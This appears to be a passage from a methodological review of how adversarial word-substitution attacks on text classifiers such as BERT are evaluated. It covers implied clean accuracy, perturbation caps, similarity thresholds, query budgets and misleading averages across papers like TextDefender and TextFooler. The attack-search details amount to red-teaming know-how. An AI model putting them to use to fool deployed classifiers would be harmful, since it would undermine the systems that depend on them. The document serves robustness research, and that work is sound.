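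Mixing clean accuracy on the full test set with clean accuracy on the attacked sample can hide a loss. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* introduces AdvFooler, a defense that adds random noise inside the model, and lists the change in clean accuracy beside each defense. The clean accuracies come from the full test set, where undefended BERT scores 95.14% on AG News. But all seven changes listed for BERT are measured from 94.20%, the clean accuracy that BERT's other figures imply for the attacked sample. AdvFooler, at 93.67%, therefore appears to lose 0.53 points. Measured from 95.14%, it loses 1.47 points, more than the paper's 1% limit. Four of the other defenses appear to gain between 0.16 and 0.87 points, but all four have small losses when measured from 95.14%.

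### Working out the clean accuracy that a table implies

Even if a paper reports clean accuracy only for the full test set, its other figures usually reveal the clean accuracy on the attacked sample. Rearranging the identity that links the three rates gives:

implied clean accuracy = robust accuracy / (1 − attack success rate)

If the attacks on a model use the same texts, the result should be the same for each attack, apart from rounding. It should also be close to the printed clean accuracy. The table applies the formula to some of the benchmark's results. The implied figures were calculated from the published ones and do not appear in the paper.

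| Model and dataset | Attack | Robust accuracy | Success rate | Implied clean accuracy | Printed clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, IMDB | TextFooler | 10.3% | 88.8% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| RanMASK, IMDB | TextFooler | 22.0% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 92.3% |
| RanMASK, IMDB | TextBugger | 18.0% | 79.2% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| RanMASK, IMDB | BERT-Attack | 36.0% | 58.4% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| DNE given the attacker's synonyms, AG News | TextFooler | 44.9% | 54.0% | 97.6% | 93.4% |
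| PGD-K with norm 1, AG News | TextFooler | 45.2% | 55.3% | 101.1% | 95.2% |
| PGD-K with norm 1, AG News | BERT-Attack | 45.3% | 52.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

RanMASK's implied accuracy is oddly low under the other two attacks, as it was under BERT-Attack. Rounding can change it by only about half a point, and all three printed success rates follow exactly if RanMASK classified 865 of the 1,000 reviews correctly before the attacks. The implied accuracy is below the printed 92.3% by roughly seven times the standard error for a sample of that size, so an unlucky draw of reviews is not a plausible explanation.

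The paper does not explain the gap, which affects the conclusion. At 92.3% clean accuracy, RanMASK loses no accuracy on IMDB, but at 86.5% it loses more than five points. Other papers do not settle which figure is right. *CERT-ED* reports 86.87% for RanMASK on the full IMDB test set, with 90% of the words hidden. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* reports 92.61%, which passes the check because the attack figures in that row imply a clean accuracy between 92.1% and 92.8%.

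PGD-K is another method that shifts word vectors during training, with a norm limiting how far it may shift them. Its TextFooler figures imply a clean accuracy of 101%, which is impossible. A quicker check is to add robust accuracy and success rate, which under the usual definitions can never total more than 100%. Here they total 100.5%. The BERT-Attack figures in the same row are consistent with the printed clean accuracy, so the error is in the TextFooler pair. If the clean accuracy of 95.2% also holds for the sample, a robust accuracy of 45.2% requires a success rate of 52.5%, and a success rate of 55.3% requires a robust accuracy of 42.6%. The published conference version and the preprint contain the same figures, and neither shows which one is wrong.

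Most of the benchmark's figures pass this check. In the main AG News table, every implied accuracy is within 1.4 points of the printed one. In the IMDB table, nine of the 12 rows are within 1.2 points. Apart from RanMASK, the exceptions are DNE, whose implied accuracy is two to four points below the printed figure, and SAFER, whose implied accuracy is about two to three points above it. RanMASK, DNE and SAFER are also the only defenses that Li and colleagues classify as ensemble-based, which means they combine the model's predictions for several altered copies of a text.

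The check is less precise when robust accuracy is very low, because rounding matters more. Undefended BERT's figures on IMDB under TextBugger (5.3% robust accuracy and a 94.3% success rate) are compatible with any clean accuracy from about 92.2% to 93.8%. The check also cannot detect a matching pair of figures in the wrong column. In a smaller table about ensembles, Li and colleagues give undefended BERT 27.2% robust accuracy and a 71.0% success rate under TextBugger. Their main table lists those figures under BERT-Attack and gives 23.5% and 75.0% for TextBugger. The misplaced pair still implies a normal-looking clean accuracy of 93.8%.

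If a paper doesn't report an attack success rate, a reader can still check that robust accuracy is no higher than clean accuracy, since an attack does not correct the model's mistakes. In the main table of *S-GBT*, accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy in 10 of 12 cases. For example, the CNN for Yahoo Answers has 63.3% clean accuracy and 90.7% accuracy under the PSO attack. This is possible because Bouri and colleagues define accuracy under attack using 1,000 texts that the model had already classified correctly, so their figure is 100% minus the attack success rate.

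Multiplying the 90.7% by the clean accuracy of 63.3% gives a robust accuracy of about 57% over all texts. Bouri and colleagues compare their 90.7% with 67.3% for GBM and report an improvement of 23.4 points. They also call the 90.7% "certified", although it comes from an attack and is not a guarantee. The 67.3% comes from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, which describes its 1,000 texts as a random sample of the test set and does not mention removing misclassified ones. If that sample did include them, S-GBT is about 10 points behind GBM in this case. After the same conversion, S-GBT is behind in all 12 comparisons between the two, by about 1 to 12 points.

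## Limiting how much of the text may change

Robust accuracy also depends on how much of each text the attack may change. The perturbation cap sets this limit, and an attack that would need to change more words than the cap allows counts as a failure. Papers often report only the cap or only the perturbation rate, which measures how much of the text the attack actually changed.

In the TextDefender benchmark, Li and colleagues define the share of changed words as:

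ρ = (number of positions i where w′ᵢ ≠ wᵢ) / L

Here L is the number of words in the text, wᵢ is the original word at position i, and w′ᵢ is the word at that position after the attack. "Spotless performance by the actor" differs from the original review in one word of five, so ρ is 20%, which is allowed under a 30% cap but not a 10% cap. The formula works only for attacks that replace words one for one, because inserting a word at the start of a text would shift every later word by one position and make them all count as changed.

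Some attacks have no cap on how many words they may change. Jin and colleagues set none for TextFooler, which changed an average of 22.0% of the words in news items and 6.1% of those in IMDB reviews when it attacked BERT. With an average of 22%, nearly every word could have changed in a few texts.

### Converting caps into words

A cap can be a share of the text or a fixed number of words. The TextDefender benchmark's cap is 30% on AG News and 10% on IMDB. The IMDB cap permits more changes despite the lower percentage because the reviews are longer. It allows about 21 words to change in an average review, compared with 13 in an average news item. Meng and colleagues gave their Geometry Attack a fixed limit of 20 words, which is close to TextDefender's limit for an average IMDB review but nearly half of an average news item. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) uses the strictest possible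 cap, allowing the attacker to replace only one word.

| Cap | Average AG News item (44 words) | Average IMDB review (208 words) |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 2% of the text | 0.5% of the text |
| 10% | 4 words | 21 words |
| 20 words | 45% of the text | 10% of the text |
| 30% | 13 words | 62 words |

The reported average length of an IMDB review differs between papers. Li and colleagues give 208 words, Jin and colleagues 215, and Meng and colleagues 292. They may have split the reviews into words differently, for instance if some counted punctuation marks. If the average is 292 words, 20 words are about 7% of an average review.

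A percentage cap applies to all the words in a text, including those the attack cannot replace. The version of TextFooler in the TextAttack library has a list of more than 200 common words that it never replaces, including "the", "not" and "never". If such words make up half of a news item, a 30% cap lets the attack replace 60% of the other words.

The cap and the size of the candidate set together determine how many altered texts an attack can choose from. If each of a text's W words has T possible replacements and the attack may change at most m words, the number of altered texts is:

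C(W, 1) × T + C(W, 2) × T² + … + C(W, m) × Tᵐ

C(W, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of W. For the five-word review with 50 candidates per word, a cap of one word allows 250 altered texts, a cap of two words allows 25,250, and no cap allows the 345 million mentioned earlier. With no cap, halving the candidates to 25 per word cuts the total to about 12 million.

With 50 candidate replacements per word, TextDefender's caps allow roughly 10³³ altered versions of an average-length news item and 10⁶⁴ of an average-length IMDB film review, before the other limits remove any. The search space is far larger on IMDB even though its percentage cap is lower. Li and colleagues suggest this is the likely reason models were generally less robust on IMDB.

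### How TextDefender chose its limits

Li and colleagues object to attacks that have no limit on how many words they can change, for two reasons. Changing too many words makes the altered text less similar to the original. Li and colleagues also consider it too difficult for defenses to resist attacks that will change every word in a sentence if they have to. The first objection is stronger, because difficulty alone does not make a test invalid.

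To choose their limits, they ran five attacks on undefended BERT and plotted robust accuracy against one limit at a time. On AG News, they held the cap at 30% and enlarged the candidate set. Robust accuracy fell more and more slowly and barely changed beyond 50 candidates per word, so they chose 50. They chose the caps of 30% and 10% from similar curves.

This procedure finds the point where looser limits stop helping the attack, but it does not test whether readers would still accept the altered texts. A limit of 50 candidates also means something different for each attack, since TextFooler's 50 need not all be synonyms and DeepWordBug's are all misspellings.

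The curves also describe only a model with no defense. An attack may need to change more words to fool a defended model, so a cap that hardly restricts attacks on undefended BERT could block many attacks on a defended version. Results from Meng and colleagues suggest that this happens. Against their undefended BERT, TextFooler changed an average of 25.7% of the words in news items and 6.5% in IMDB reviews. Against a BERT trained on altered texts, the averages were 29.3% and 12.7%. Caps of 30% for news and 10% for IMDB would have made many of those successful attacks fail. Some of the robust accuracy that defenses gain in the benchmark may therefore come from texts that the model would misclassify if the attack could change a few more words.

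### Similarity thresholds

A cap limits how many words change but not what replaces them. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a review that says a film has "some clever bits". TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens", and a stricter version of the attack changed it to "traits". Both replacements fooled the classifier and altered one word, so the perturbation rate is the same.

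The stricter version differs mainly in its two similarity thresholds, one for words and one for sentences. The word threshold applies to cosine similarity, which is 1 if two word vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Software does not always use the published thresholds. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 for words, but according to a comment in TextAttack's code, their released program used 0.5. For sentences, the program was supposed to compute 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two sentence vectors in radians. It omitted the division by π and required 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which limits the angle to half a radian, or about 29 degrees. In the correct formula, a threshold of 0.5 would permit angles of up to 90 degrees, so TextAttack uses 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.84, to reproduce the original limit. The TextDefender benchmark's sentence threshold of 0.84 follows TextFooler's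 setting and therefore results from this programming error.

TextAttack's implementation of the sentence check compares each new version with the text before the latest replacement, not with the original, so small shifts in meaning can add up. It also examines 15 words at a time and skips shorter texts, so it would not check the five-word review about the actor.

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set stricter thresholds. Crowdworkers judged whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence, and their answers led to a word threshold of 0.9. Using this threshold, the researchers generated altered texts at five sentence thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99. Ten people rated each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, they agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The sentence scores came from a different encoder than TextFooler's, so this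 0.98 is not on the same scale as TextFooler's 0.84.

The researchers also added a grammar checker to reject replacements that introduce errors. They then attacked BERT classifiers with all three limits in place, and again with each limit removed in turn. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attack | IMDB | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
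| Tightened attack | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Tightened, without word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Tightened, without sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Tightened, without grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The word threshold mattered most. Without it, the attack did slightly better on IMDB than the original TextFooler, even though the strict sentence threshold still applied. A paper that reports only a sentence threshold therefore omits what may be the most important limit.

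Removing the grammar check made little difference while the two thresholds were still in place. Used alone, the check might have blocked many attacks, because in half of the texts that TextFooler altered, the checker found more errors than in the original.

Morris and colleagues chose thresholds at which replacements were acceptable on average, so the thresholds let some bad replacements through and reject some good ones. The tightened attack's 13.9% is therefore not the share of IMDB reviews that a valid word substitution could flip. For the same reason, some evaluations also check the altered texts after the attack. Morris and colleagues say that other uses may call for looser limits.

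Loosening a threshold can even lower the perturbation rate. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence check, BERT's accuracy under attack on IMDB fell from 13.6% to 11.2%, and the share of changed words fell from 6.1% to 4.0%. The attack needed fewer replacements because it could use ones the check would have rejected. A low perturbation rate is therefore weak evidence that an attack preserves meaning.

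### One search method, three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues measured how much the source of replacements matters by running the same search methods under three sets of rules. One set took replacements from word vectors, as TextFooler does. Another used HowNet, a database that breaks words into basic units of meaning, and the third used WordNet, a database of English words grouped by synonym. All three required replacements to be the same part of speech as the original word.

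The table shows success rates against BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews. The third column is for a greedy search that ranks words by deleting them, as TextFooler does. The last column gives the range across all ten search methods, with no limit on queries.

| Source of replacements | Similarity thresholds | Greedy search with ranking | All ten search methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 0.9 for words, 0.9 for the text | 33.7% | 29.9% to 47.2% |
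| HowNet | 0.9 for the text | 91.9% | 72.3% to 96.6% |
| WordNet | 0.9 for the text | 54.3% | 53.7% to 74.9% |

The same search succeeded nearly three times as often with HowNet as with word vectors, even though all the thresholds are 0.9. Yoo and colleagues set no word threshold for HowNet or WordNet, partly because some words in these databases might have no vector and partly because they trusted the databases to list similar words. Based on the removal tests above, the missing word threshold probably explains much of the gap. The text thresholds are not fully comparable either, because the WordNet rules used a different similarity score from the other two.

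The choice of replacements mattered more here than the choice of search method. With HowNet, the weakest search, which tried words in random order, succeeded on 72.3% of the reviews. With word vectors, the strongest search succeeded on 47.2%. A paper that introduced random ordering and HowNet together, and compared them with the best existing search using word vectors, could report a gain of 25 percentage points for a worse search method.

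Yoo and colleagues found published comparisons between attacks with different limits. In the worst case they cite, a 2019 paper claimed that its method beat an older attack, although only the older attack had limits meant to preserve meaning. The TextAttack documentation warns that when the limits differ, a higher success rate may come from a less restrictive search space.

### TextFooler and the genetic attack

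The older attack in that example was a genetic attack from 2018. It keeps a population of altered texts, changes a word in each, and combines pairs of them, favoring the texts that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct answer. Jin and colleagues compared it with TextFooler and reported that TextFooler was better on both standard measures. Against an LSTM on IMDB, TextFooler had a success rate of 99.7% and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack had a success rate of 97.0% and changed 14.7%.

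But the two attacks followed different rules. According to Morris and colleagues, the genetic attack required a word similarity of at least 0.75, while TextFooler accepted 0.5. TextFooler could therefore use many replacements that the genetic attack had to reject. To separate the search from the rules, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits against BERT on 1,000 short film reviews:

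| Limits | Measure | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Success rate | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| | Words changed | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| Tightened | Success rate | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| | Words changed | 11.1% | 11.0% |

The genetic search now had the higher success rate under both sets of limits and changed slightly fewer words, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's apparent advantage came from looser limits, not a better search.

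The experiment used a different model and dataset from the original comparison, so it does not show how the LSTM on IMDB would have fared. The 1.4-point gap under the tightened limits is small enough to be chance. The 3.9-point gap under TextFooler's own limits is harder to dismiss, but in the paper's main results TextFooler scores 86.6% on the same dataset, not 91.1%. There is therefore good evidence that TextFooler's search is no better than the genetic one, but weaker evidence that it is worse.

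### Why averages over successful attacks mislead

Papers usually average the perturbation rate over successful attacks only. A defense changes which attacks succeed, so it also changes which texts are in the average. Many papers still treat a higher average as a sign of robustness, because the attack had to change more of the text to succeed. Meng and colleagues say so explicitly.

Suppose an attack flips the model's answer on eight texts after changing 4%, 4%, 8%, 8%, 12%, 12%, 16% and 16% of the words, an average of 10%. A defense then protects the last four texts completely, and the attack now has to change 6%, 6%, 10% and 10% of the words in the first four. Every text has become harder to attack, but the average has dropped to 8% because it no longer includes the four texts that needed the most changes.

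Tightening an attack's limits can have the same effect. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, stricter limits cut the success rate of TextFooler's search from 91.1% to 10.6% and the share of changed words from 18.9% to 11.1%. Stricter limits can't make it possible to flip a text with fewer changes than before, so the remaining successes were probably mostly on texts that needed few changes to begin with.

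Meng and colleagues' results include similar cases. They compared an ordinary BERT with one given extra training on unlabeled altered texts. The extra training lowered the success rate in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four attacks, but in four of those combinations the share of replaced words also fell. The clearest case is the BAE attack on IMDB, where the success rate fell from 54.0% to 48.0% and the share of replaced words from 3.0% to 2.3%. If a higher share means more robustness, the model became more robust by the first measure and less robust by the second. If the averages cover only successful attacks, the share may have fallen because the attack succeeded on a different set of reviews.

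The same problem can make a stronger attack look worse. Suppose one attack flips 50 texts by changing 5% of the words in each. A second attack flips the same 50 texts with the same number of changes, and another 40 by changing 15%. The second attack's average is 9.4%, compared with 5% for the first, even though both change the same number of words in the texts they both flip.

Adding the failed attacks to the average does not solve the problem, because their figures show only how much of the text had changed when the attack stopped. The number of changes needed to flip the classifier's prediction, if any number would, remains unknown. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports successes and failures separately for attacks on a RoBERTa classifier of IMDB reviews, counting only altered reviews that kept their original sentiment.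 The genetic attack replaced 6.9% of the words when it succeeded and 14.0% when it failed; for BAE, the figures were 4.0% and 9.6%.

### Comparing the same texts, or plotting success against the cap

One remedy is to compare perturbation rates only on texts where every attack succeeded. Yoo and colleagues do this for ten search methods. One of them, particle swarm optimization, moves many altered texts toward the best ones found so far. When replacement words came from word vectors, it had the highest success rate on the Yelp reviews, 47.2%. On the reviews that all ten methods could flip, it changed an average of 6.6% of the words. Beam search, which keeps the eight most promising altered texts at each step, had a success rate of 42.7% but changed only 3.2% of the words on those same reviews. Because both averages cover the same reviews, the difference is not due to which texts each method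 could flip.

The same approach works for defenses. In the invented example with eight texts, the attack succeeds against both models on the first four. The average for those four rises from 6% without the defense to 8% with it, which correctly shows that they became harder to attack. But the shared texts are the easy ones. In the comparison by Yoo and colleagues, the weakest search succeeded on only 29.9% of the Yelp reviews, so the averages cover at most that share of the reviews.

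Plotting the success rate against the cap keeps all the texts in view. A failed attack then counts as a failure at every cap instead of dropping out. For the invented example, the curve would go through these points:

| Cap | Success rate without the defense | Success rate with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25% | 0% |
| 8% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 12% | 75% | 50% |
| 16% | 100% | 50% |

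The defense never raises the attack success rate. It makes no difference at a 10% cap and halves the rate at a 16% cap, so a paper that tested only one of these caps would not show that the effect depends on the cap.

For an attack like TextFooler, researchers can plot the curve from a single run without a cap. The search is greedy, so a cap only stops it earlier. If they record how many words each successful attack changed, they can work out the success rate at any cap. This doesn't work for searches that would choose different words under a tighter cap.

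A few papers do report several levels of change. *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (2024) tests an attack on nouns, verbs and adjectives at four levels. These are the accuracies of its CNN classifier:

| Words changed | IMDB | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 1% | 54% | 85% | 81% |
| 5% | 73% | 70% | 55% |
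| 10% | 62% | 58% | 18% |
| 15% | 61% | 43% | 15% |

On Yelp, the attack looks mild at 1% and severe at 10%, so reporting only one level would have been misleading. On IMDB, accuracy is unexpectedly lowest at the smallest level of change. This should not happen if the levels are upper limits, since a 5% limit permits every altered text that a 1% limit permits. The levels therefore seem to be fixed amounts of change. If the same reviews were used at each level, an attacker allowed to change up to 5% of the words could use the 1% versions and hold accuracy on IMDB to 54% or less, instead of the 73% in the table.

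## Limiting and reporting queries

Robust accuracy depends on the query budget as well as the perturbation cap, because an attack that fails with 100 queries per text may succeed with 1,000.

Queries cost an attacker money if the service charges for them, and a long series of nearly identical texts may expose the attack. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give both as reasons to test attacks with small query budgets. For researchers, the main drawback of queries is the computing time they take, and Yoo and colleagues use the number of queries as a proxy for that time.

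The count covers only requests to the victim model, so an attack can lower it by doing some of its computation elsewhere. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) ranked words with a second network trained on similar texts, and queried the victim only to test replacements. Against BERT on IMDB, the attack used 873.5 queries on average, compared with 980.5 for TextFooler. Ranking by deletion takes about one query per word, and the reviews averaged 215 words, so skipping it should have saved about 215 queries. The actual saving was about half that, probably because the second network ranked words less accurately. The attack changed 22 words on average, while TextFooler changed 18.7. On film reviews of about 20 words, the attack saved no queries against BERT.

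### How the number of queries grows with text length

Let W again be the number of words in a text and T the number of replacements for each. A greedy search with a word ranking, like TextFooler's, tests the replacements for each word at most once. The other searches that Yoo and colleagues compared do more work:

- Full greedy search has no ranking. At each step it tests every replacement for every word, which takes up to W × T queries, and keeps the best one. It may need as many as W steps.
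- Beam search does the same for each of the b best texts found so far.
- In each of g rounds, the genetic attack picks one word in each of its p texts and tests the replacements for that word.
- Particle swarm optimization does the same for every word in each of its p texts.

The table shows how the maximum number of queries grows and how each search performed against BERT on Yelp reviews, with replacements from word vectors and no limit on queries. The averages cover only successful attacks.

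| Search | Growth in queries | If the text doubles in length | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with ranking by deletion | W × T | doubles | 33.7% | 189 |
| Full greedy | W² × T | quadruples | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam search (b = 8) | b × W² × T | quadruples | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Genetic | g × p × T | no change | 37.6% | 5,098 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | doubles | 47.2% | 20,279 |

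The growth rates describe the worst case, which for a 152-word review with 50 replacements per word is 7,600 queries for greedy search with a ranking and more than 1.1 million for full greedy search. Actual counts are much lower because the similarity checks reject many candidates before they reach the model and a search stops when it succeeds.

Particle swarm optimization flipped 13.5 percentage points more of the reviews than greedy search with a ranking, but used 107 times as many queries. Full greedy search flipped 5.8 points more than the ranked version, with about four times as many queries. The gains were smaller on short film reviews. Beam search and particle swarm optimization both succeeded on 21.8% of them, using 175 and 2,413 queries respectively, while greedy search with a ranking succeeded on 17.0% using 29. In theory, the number of queries the genetic attack uses does not depend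 on text length, but this helps little on short texts because the attack has to maintain 60 altered texts at once. It used 516 queries on these reviews.

A high query count can also reflect an inefficient search. On IMDB with HowNet replacements, Maheshwary and colleagues measured a 99.0% success rate for particle swarm optimization against BERT, with an average of 81,351 queries. Their own attack reached 97.4% with an average of 737 queries. When ranking words, it groups altered texts with similar meanings and queries the model on one text from each group.

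### How the budget changes which attack looks strongest

Yoo and colleagues also calculated success rates at every budget up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on short film reviews. Searches that used a word ranking did best at small budgets. Full greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew, and the genetic attack and particle swarm optimization lagged behind.

The benefit of ranking words by deletion depends on the query budget. Ranking beat random order at all but the smallest budgets, where random order was more successful because ranking uses one query per word before the attack tests any replacement. With a budget of 150 queries, for example, the attack would run out before it had ranked every word of a 152-word review.

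Guo and colleagues report a similar reversal between two of the standard attacks. They attacked BERT with three budgets per dataset, which they based on the average number of queries that TextFooler needs. These are the success rates on two of their datasets:

| Dataset | Queries allowed | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| | 100 | 58.9% | 51.9% |
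| | 150 | 63.3% | 73.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 200 | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| | 400 | 63.2% | 63.0% |
| | 600 | 76.4% | 80.1% |

On the film reviews, TextBugger leads by 19 points with a budget of 50 queries but trails by 10 with a budget of 150. If a paper included only one of these budgets, that choice would determine which attack appeared clearly better.

Attacks with similar success rates when queries are unlimited can also differ widely under a query limit. Without a limit, Maheshwary and colleagues' attack succeeded on 96.4% of IMDB reviews against BERT, and PWWS succeeded on 97.5% under the same replacement rules. With a limit of 1,000 queries per review, their attack flipped at least 200 more of 500 reviews than the best competing attack did. In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with a different attack, which was several times as successful as TextFooler and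 PWWS at low query limits. The success rates converged as the limit increased.

### TextDefender's budget rule

Li and colleagues tie the budget to the length of the text:

query budget = largest candidate set × number of words

With 50 candidates per word, the budget is 2,200 queries for an average AG News item of 44 words and 10,400 for an average IMDB review of 208 words. This is about enough for a greedy attack with a word ranking to go through the whole text. Li and colleagues consider greedy attacks strong enough for a benchmark. They also argue that allowing massive numbers of queries is unfair to defenses, since almost no model stays accurate under such attacks, and that a benchmark has to finish in a reasonable time.

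For the attacks in the benchmark, this is a generous limit, since all three averaged fewer than 500 queries against undefended BERT.

The budget severely limits other searches. If the similarity checks rejected nothing, full greedy search and beam search would use up the budget on their first step. Li and colleagues tried the genetic attack and particle swarm optimization in preliminary tests, but left them out because they were slow and did poorly under the budget.

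The rule therefore excludes the searches that Yoo and colleagues found most successful. It would allow 7,600 queries for an average Yelp review, while particle swarm optimization averaged 20,279 on the reviews it flipped. The exclusion makes sense if the benchmark is meant to represent attackers who pay for each query. But an attacker who makes more queries could push robust accuracy below the benchmark's figures, and the published tables don't show by how much. The 13.5-point gap on Yelp is for a model with no defense, and the gap could be larger or smaller for a defended model.

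### How a small budget flatters a defense

Guo and colleagues' results for TextFooler show how much the query budget alone can change the attack success rate. Against the same undefended BERT, the attack succeeded on 16.1% of AG News items with a limit of 100 queries, 36.2% with 200 and 55.9% with 300. On IMDB, its success rate was 40.3% with a limit of 400 queries, 66.0% with 700 and 75.0% with 1,000.

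They do not list robust accuracy, but their AG News percentages are consistent with a sample of 500 items, of which the model classified 472 correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy would then be 79.2% with 100 queries, 60.2% with 200 and 41.6% with 300. FreeLB++, the best defense in TextDefender's main AG News table, had 51.5% robust accuracy under TextFooler with a limit of about 2,200 queries. An undefended BERT model can therefore appear far more robust than FreeLB++ if the attack on it is limited to 100 queries. The two papers' other limits also differ, and the robust accuracies alone don't show any of these differences.

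A paper can unintentionally make a defense look more robust than it is, for instance by lowering the query budget to save time when the defense is slow to test. The comparison with the undefended model is fair only if both models are attacked with the same budget.

### Two ways to average queries

Yoo and colleagues average the number of queries over successful attacks. Maheshwary and colleagues do the same. Li and colleagues define their figure as the average number of times the attacker queries the model, which covers failed attacks too. If s is the success rate and the averages for successes and failures are known, then:

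average over all attacks = s × average for successes + (1 − s) × average for failures

A failed attack usually costs more than a successful one, because it does not stop early. Suppose successes cost 200 queries each and failures 600. A defense then halves the success rate from 80% to 40% but leaves both costs the same:

| | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 40% |
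| Average over successes | 200 | 200 |
| Average over all attacks | 280 | 440 |
| Total queries per success | 350 | 1,100 |

The average number of queries over all attacks rises from 280 to 440, although a successful attack takes no more queries than before. The average rises only because fewer attacks succeed, so listing both the higher average and the lower success rate in a table as evidence for the defense means counting one improvement twice.

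The average over successes, by contrast, leaves out the queries used on failed attacks. Like the average perturbation rate, it also changes when the defense changes which texts are attacked successfully.

The last row gives the total number of queries divided by the number of successes. This comes closest to the number of queries an attacker needs for each working altered text. Readers can calculate it by dividing the average over all attacks by the success rate (440/0.40 = 1,100), but not if a paper reports only the average over successes.

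Hossam and colleagues recognized that a query count isn't enough to judge an attack, since an attack can use fewer queries by stopping early. They proposed dividing the drop in accuracy by the average number of queries. The last column shows this measure for four attacks, calculated from the results that Lv and colleagues report for one BERT model with 90.9% clean accuracy on IMDB.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Average queries | Points of accuracy lost per query |
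|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 62.8% | 125.1 | 0.22 |
| BufferSearch | 11.7% | 501.6 | 0.16 |
| TextFooler | 11.2% | 693.8 | 0.11 |
| PWWS | 13.5% | 3,240.5 | 0.02 |

The attack that samples altered texts at random ranks first by this ratio, although it leaves most reviews correctly classified. The easiest texts need the fewest queries, so an attack can score well by flipping those and giving up on the rest. The ratio is useful for comparing attacks with similar success rates, such as BufferSearch and TextFooler.

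BufferSearch also makes the number of queries per text harder to interpret, because it records which replacements lowered the model's confidence on earlier texts and tests only the most promising ones on later texts. Its average of 501.6 queries therefore applies to a run of 1,000 reviews. An attacker with only one review to alter would have no such record to use.

### Query counts as evidence of robustness

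Li and colleagues treat a high query count as a point in a defense's favor. However, Lv and colleagues found that the count for a single model ranged from 125 to 3,241 depending on the attack, so query counts can help evaluate a defense only if the attack stays the same.

Even then, the benchmark's own results do not support the claim well. These are some of its defenses on IMDB under TextFooler, in order of query count:

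| Defense | Average queries | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 1,701.7 | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 1,493.4 | 22.0% |
| DNE | 1,222.5 | 28.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 1,025.9 | 45.3% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 837.1 | 19.0% |
| MixADA | 523.0 | 19.0% |
| No defense | 488.2 | 10.3% |

The attack used almost 50% more queries against RanMASK than against FreeLB++, but RanMASK had less than half the robust accuracy. Adversarial data augmentation and MixADA, which both add altered texts to the training data, had the same robust accuracy, yet the attack used 60% more queries against adversarial data augmentation. Query count would therefore be a poor guide for choosing between defenses, although it is somewhat related to robust accuracy, since the undefended model has the lowest count.

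In one case on AG News, ASCC raised robust accuracy under TextBugger from 23.5% to 37.0%. The average number of queries would be expected to rise as well, but it fell from 320.6 to 307.4.

The three highest counts on IMDB belong to the three defenses that combine predictions for several altered copies of a text. Under the 10% cap, an attack may change about 21 words of an average review. If it changed every word it tried, it would need 208 queries for the ranking and at most 1,050 for the replacements, or about 1,260 in total. The averages for SAFER and RanMASK are higher, so TextFooler must have tried many words without changing them, which happens when no replacement lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer. Trying these words uses queries but does not count toward the cap. RanMASK made the search less efficient, but TextFooler still changed the model's prediction for about three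 quarters of the reviews it had first classified correctly.

Each query to these defenses also takes more computation. The benchmark's versions average the predictions for 100 altered copies of each AG News item and 16 copies of each IMDB review, but each request from the attacker counts as one query. RanMASK's 1,493 queries on IMDB thus required about 23,900 predictions from the underlying BERT model, compared with 1,026 for FreeLB++. Counting requests is the right way to measure the attacker's effort, but it leaves out the defender's extra computation, since the model also needs 16 predictions for every genuine review.

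### Publishing the budget and a curve

Three attack papers from 2026 state their budgets clearly. Guo and colleagues give three budgets for each dataset and count every query, including those used to find an attack's first successful text. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares eight attacks with 100 queries per text and also tests budgets from 50 to 500. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) makes the budget part of its definition of a successful attack. Its method runs up to three attacks in sequence on the same text, and each gets only the queries left by the earlier ones. If each had a fresh budget, the sequence could use three times as many queries as the single attacks it is compared with.

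Stating the query budget is still not enough to make results comparable across papers. In *PivotAttack*, an attack called LeapAttack succeeded on 6.1% of Yelp reviews against BERT with 100 queries, but in *LBA* it succeeded on 97.1% with 200. The extra 100 queries are unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. In *PivotAttack*, LeapAttack changed an average of 2.6% of the words, compared with 23.0% in *LBA*, so the two papers apparently allowed it to change very different amounts of text.

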